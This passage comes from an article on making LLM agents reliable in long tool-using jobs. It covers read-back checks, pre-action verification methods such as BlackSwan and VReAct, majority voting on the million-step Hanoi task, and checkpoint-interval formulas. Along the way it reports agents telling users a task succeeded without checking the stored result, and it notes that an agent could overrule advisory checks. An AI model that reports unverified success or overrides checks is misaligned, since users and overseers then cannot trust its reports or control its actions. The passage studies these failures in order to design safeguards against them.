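The last row of the table describes a version that saves the agent a separate request, because the service automatically returns the stored object after every write. In the calendar example, the response would contain `"accepted": true` and also an empty list of participants. The success rate was 79%, compared with 45% when the test was repeated without remedies. In 59 of the 77 remaining failures, the agent received an object that showed the wrong state and did not write again.

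One possible reason is that "accepted" looks like the end of the task. The earlier task had ended with a similar response, followed by a message to the user that all was well, so the agent may have continued that pattern. Lack of ability is a less likely explanation. MiniMax-M3 and Muse-Glimmer-30B account for about 60 of the 77 failures, with success rates of 43% and 57%. When instructed to compare the stored state with the request, both succeeded in more than 80% of tasks, so they could recognize the error but often didn't look for it.

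A harness can make this comparison itself. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes a useful design in which each action has its own read-only test of whether it had the intended effect. The test can return true, false or unknown. "Unknown" is necessary because some databases take a moment to show a change, and an agent that treats the delay as a failure may write twice. The test changes nothing, so it is safe to repeat. But it catches only the errors that its definition of success covers. For example, a test that checks only an event's title would pass an event that is missing its participants.

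For customer 38, a test that compares the stored plan with the agent's call would find "standard" in both and pass. The record would also contain "contract hold: yes", but that would help only if the test compared the record with the user's request.

### A check that agents copied

Agents can also pick up a checking habit from their transcript, as they did when Xu and colleagues wrote the earlier task by hand. In both versions of this task, the agent made a call that was correct at the time. It then read back the stored event and confirmed it in one version, but only reported that the event was scheduled in the other.

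| Earlier task | Agents that read back after their first write in the final task (%) | Success after the change (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own | 30 | 46 |
| Hand-written, with a read-back | 84 | 88 |
| Hand-written, without a read-back | 17 | 58 |

The tendency to copy that made agents write "attendees" again also made them read the event again, and in this case imitation helped. (It is less clear why the hand-written task without a read-back also did better than the agent's own.)

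Many studies of agent memory use histories that the researchers wrote. A study whose histories happened to include a check would have measured only about a fifth of the harm that out-of-date experience caused here.

It also suggests an easy remedy, which is to show the agent a worked example that includes a read-back. A copied read-back has an advantage over a copied sentence such as "I have checked for holds", because the tool returns fresh information even if the agent made the call out of habit, though the agent might still ignore it. The experiment involved only one earlier task, so it can't show whether agents would still notice a wrong result after 37 read-backs that found no problems.

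### Looking for reasons not to act

Checking an action before it runs can prevent harm instead of repairing it. *PolicyGuard* (2026) uses one extra model call for each action that would change something. The call receives the proposed action, the rules and the conversation, marks each requirement as met or not met, then allows or blocks the action.

Heo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* that such checks often test the wrong thing. Suppose a user wants to split a dinner bill among the people who came. An agent can correctly confirm the amount and the guest list and still charge someone who cancelled by message.

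Their method, BlackSwan, holds back each write and has the model state what the write should achieve. The model then lists specific ways the write could be wrong, and only after that looks for evidence, using read-only calls. If the evidence confirms any of these suspicions, the agent has to propose something else. For customer 38, an obvious suspicion is that the customer has a contract hold, and the record in the transcript would confirm it.

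Oh and colleagues tested this in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps such as email and payments. On the harder set of 417 tasks, Qwen3.5-27B completed 58% without checks and 85% with BlackSwan. ACCORD, an earlier method that looks for evidence in favor of an action, reached 64% in Oh and colleagues' reconstruction and 70% in its original paper.

They also separated two features of the method, with the model's thinking mode turned off. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed:

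| Question | Concerns written down before looking | Concerns formed while looking |
|---|---|---|
| How could this action be wrong? | 81.6 | 72.7 |
| What must be true for it to be right? | 76.0 | 72.6 |

Asking how the action could be wrong helped only if the model first committed to a list. Oh and colleagues think that a model otherwise tends to raise concerns that will be easy to dismiss. BlackSwan also made roughly 0.8 to 0.9 new reads per check, compared with about 0.3 for ACCORD, so some of its advantage may come from collecting more evidence.

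With three of the four models tested, BlackSwan completed 1.4 to 2.3 times as many tasks as an agent without checks, but cost 1.5 to 9.4 times as much. The fourth, GLM-5.3-Flash, already completed 78% of tasks without checks and gained only six percentage points. The model also raises and tests its suspicions with the earlier transcript in its context, so after dismissing the same suspicion for 37 customers, it might dismiss it for customer 38 too. The experiment wasn't designed to test whether this happens.

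The most common error in AppWorld was leaving something out. A check on writes can't easily catch this, because the agent never proposes the missing write. BlackSwan still reduced omissions, to 16 per 100 tasks compared with 25 for ACCORD, partly because it also checked the action that ended the task. It rejected that action in 21% of runs that went on to fail and in 3% of those that succeeded.

Some checks before an action need no model. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) describes a program that checks a proposed shell command against the options the installed tool has. Such a check works only if the command contains something to compare. An instruction to insert text "after line 12" will go through even if line 12 is now something else, but an edit that quotes the line it should follow will fail visibly if that line is gone.

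The same idea would work for customer 38. The update tool could require the agent to state the customer's hold status, and the database could reject any call in which that status was wrong or was "yes". An agent that wrote "no" out of habit would then get an error. A simpler option would be for the harness to refuse every plan change for a customer with a hold.

Such a refusal works only if the agent cannot overrule it. *VReAct* (2026) requires the software that controls the agent to enforce the result of a check, instead of passing it to the model as advice. It also limits the number of rejections, and once the limit is reached, the agent stops and names the level of the task that failed. Without a limit, an ambiguous request could lead to the same objection to every new proposal, a problem Oh and colleagues acknowledge in their own method.

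### Voting and the million-step task

If errors are random, several attempts at the same step will rarely produce the same wrong answer, so taking the most common answer should remove most errors. Sinha and colleagues tested this on the running-sum task by having Gemma3 answer each turn several times without written reasoning and taking the most common sum. Together, the attempts used about as much text as one answer with reasoning. Accuracy rose only slightly and stayed well below what the model achieved by reasoning step by step.

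Voting produced a very different result in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025). The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes $2^{20}-1$, or 1,048,575, moves.

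They used a separate model call for every move. Each prompt contained the rules, a strategy for solving the puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and the model had to return the next move and the new position. The harness passed that position to the next call. The prompt never included the thousands of earlier moves, so the model had no long run of steps to imitate and no growing list of errors to cause self-conditioning.

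For each move, the harness collected answers until one of them had three more votes than any other. To see why a small lead is enough, suppose that a single answer is right with probability $p$ and that all wrong answers are the same, which is the worst case. The right answer then wins with a lead of $k$ votes with probability

$$P_{\text{step}} = \frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

and the chance of completing $s$ steps without an error is $P_{\text{step}}^{\,s}$. With $p = 0.999$, a model that answered each step once would make about 1,050 errors in the full puzzle. Requiring a lead of two votes gives a 35% chance of no errors at all, and a lead of three gives 99.9%. The necessary lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so longer tasks need few extra votes per step.

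The harness also threw away answers that were longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. In the tests, answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time, compared with roughly 0.1% for shorter ones. Discarding badly formatted answers reduced the number of steps where the first two votes were both wrong.

The system, running on the small model GPT-4.1 mini, made every move correctly. Most steps needed the minimum of three votes, but one took 18 rounds.

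The result depends on conditions that many agent tasks don't meet. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy and defined the steps in advance. Each step needed only a short description of the current state, and the right answer had to be more likely than any wrong one. They point out that a program could have solved the puzzle directly, but their aim was to test reliable execution. They did not run the same voting scheme with the full history left in, so we can't tell how much of the success came from removing the history.

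For voting to work, the errors also had to be largely independent. In a trial of 10,000 steps, two separate runs never went wrong at the same step. This independence may be why voting helped so much more here than in the running sum, where every vote was based on the same history, including its earlier mistakes, though the tasks and models also differed.

More votes can't remove an error that the voters share. *Odds Law* (2026) gives a simple formula for this. If $\gamma$ is the correlation between any two voters, then $n$ voters are worth about

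$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\gamma}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, even an unlimited number of voters is worth no more than five. Using different models helps less than one might hope. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) took correlations measured between open models from different families and calculated what an unlimited vote would achieve if each model were right 80% of the time. Between 21% and 90% of a single model's error would remain.

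When Xu and colleagues' agents had incomplete documentation and out-of-date experience, every first write used the old meaning of the number, so a vote among them would have unanimously supported the error.

The plan-change job suits Meyerson and colleagues' approach well. A fresh call could receive one customer's record and the user's request, with the sentence about holds next to the hold flag. A single call per customer might be reliable enough without voting. Fixing a bug is harder to divide this way, because the agent doesn't know the steps until it has explored the code.

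### Checking every tenth write

Checking every step may take too much time or compute, so a harness might check only some of them. For example, an agent that makes 100 writes might read back every tenth one and compare only that record with the request. Whether this works depends on the kind of error.

If the tool silently changes after item 40 and the agent keeps using the old form, every write from item 41 onward is wrong. The check at item 40 passes and the one at item 50 fails, so the fault must have begun between them. The agent then has ten writes to repair, instead of the 60 it would have had if it had checked only at the end.

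Now suppose that the tool stays the same, but each write has an independent 2% chance of being wrong. The job then contains two errors on average, and each has only a one in ten chance of falling on a checked item. The probability that the checks find any error at all is

$$1 - 0.98^{10} \approx 18\%$$

Even if all ten checks pass, there is an 84% chance that at least one of the other 90 writes is wrong. Spot checks are therefore good at finding persistent faults but often miss isolated slips. They would also miss customer 38, unless the checked items happened to include other customers with holds.

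To catch isolated slips, each check has to cover everything since the last one. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, worked out how often to run such a check. If each step costs one unit, a check costs $c$, the error rate is $\varepsilon$, and any error sends the agent back to the last checkpoint, then the expected cost of $n$ steps with a check every $k$ steps is

$$T(k) = \frac{n}{k}\,(k+c)\,(1-\varepsilon)^{-k}$$

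Checking more often adds work, but it leaves fewer steps to redo after an error. When errors are rare, the best interval between checks is roughly $\sqrt{c/\varepsilon}$ steps, where $c$ is the work of one check, measured in steps, and $\varepsilon$ is the error rate per step. With a 2% error rate and a check that takes as much work as one step, the interval is about seven steps.

They tested the formula with GPT-6 Astra on chains of 16 arithmetic steps with very large numbers, where the model made an error in 4.9% of steps. Without checks, it completed 51 of 100 chains correctly. The formula recommended a check every four steps. That schedule cost the least of those that met the target, and only one of 100 chains failed. A program did the checking, at an assumed price, so the test provides little evidence about checks by another model.

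The formula also assumes that the agent can undo its steps, and that a check takes the same amount of work however many steps it covers. But reading back ten records one by one takes ten times as much work as reading back one. Zhao and colleagues show that in such cases, checking after every step takes the least work overall.

### Where to put the checks

A fixed schedule also doesn't adapt to what is happening in the task. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) compared checks at regular intervals with checks started by a learned trigger. On the web tasks of WebArena, the triggered checks were more accurate and cost less. On the longer tasks of OSWorld, regular checks were nearly as accurate as triggered ones but cost much more.

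In the plan-change job, it makes sense for the agent to check when the pattern is most likely to break. Reading back the first write would take one extra call, and if the tool had changed before the job began, the agent would find out with only one record to repair. A new tool definition or an unusual value in a record is another good reason to check. The agent needs to check writes it can't undo before making them because, as *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) notes, analyzing the finished log can't prevent harm.

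Checks that a program can make should come first, since they take little enough computation to run on every item. A program can refuse plan changes for customers with a hold using one database lookup per write and no model calls, which would block customer 38's update. Having the agent read back all 50 customers would add as many as 50 calls to a job of about 100.

At the end, a single query could list every customer who had a hold but whose plan had changed, and every customer on the basic plan who had no hold. The second list would also show customers the agent had skipped, which no check on its writes could find.
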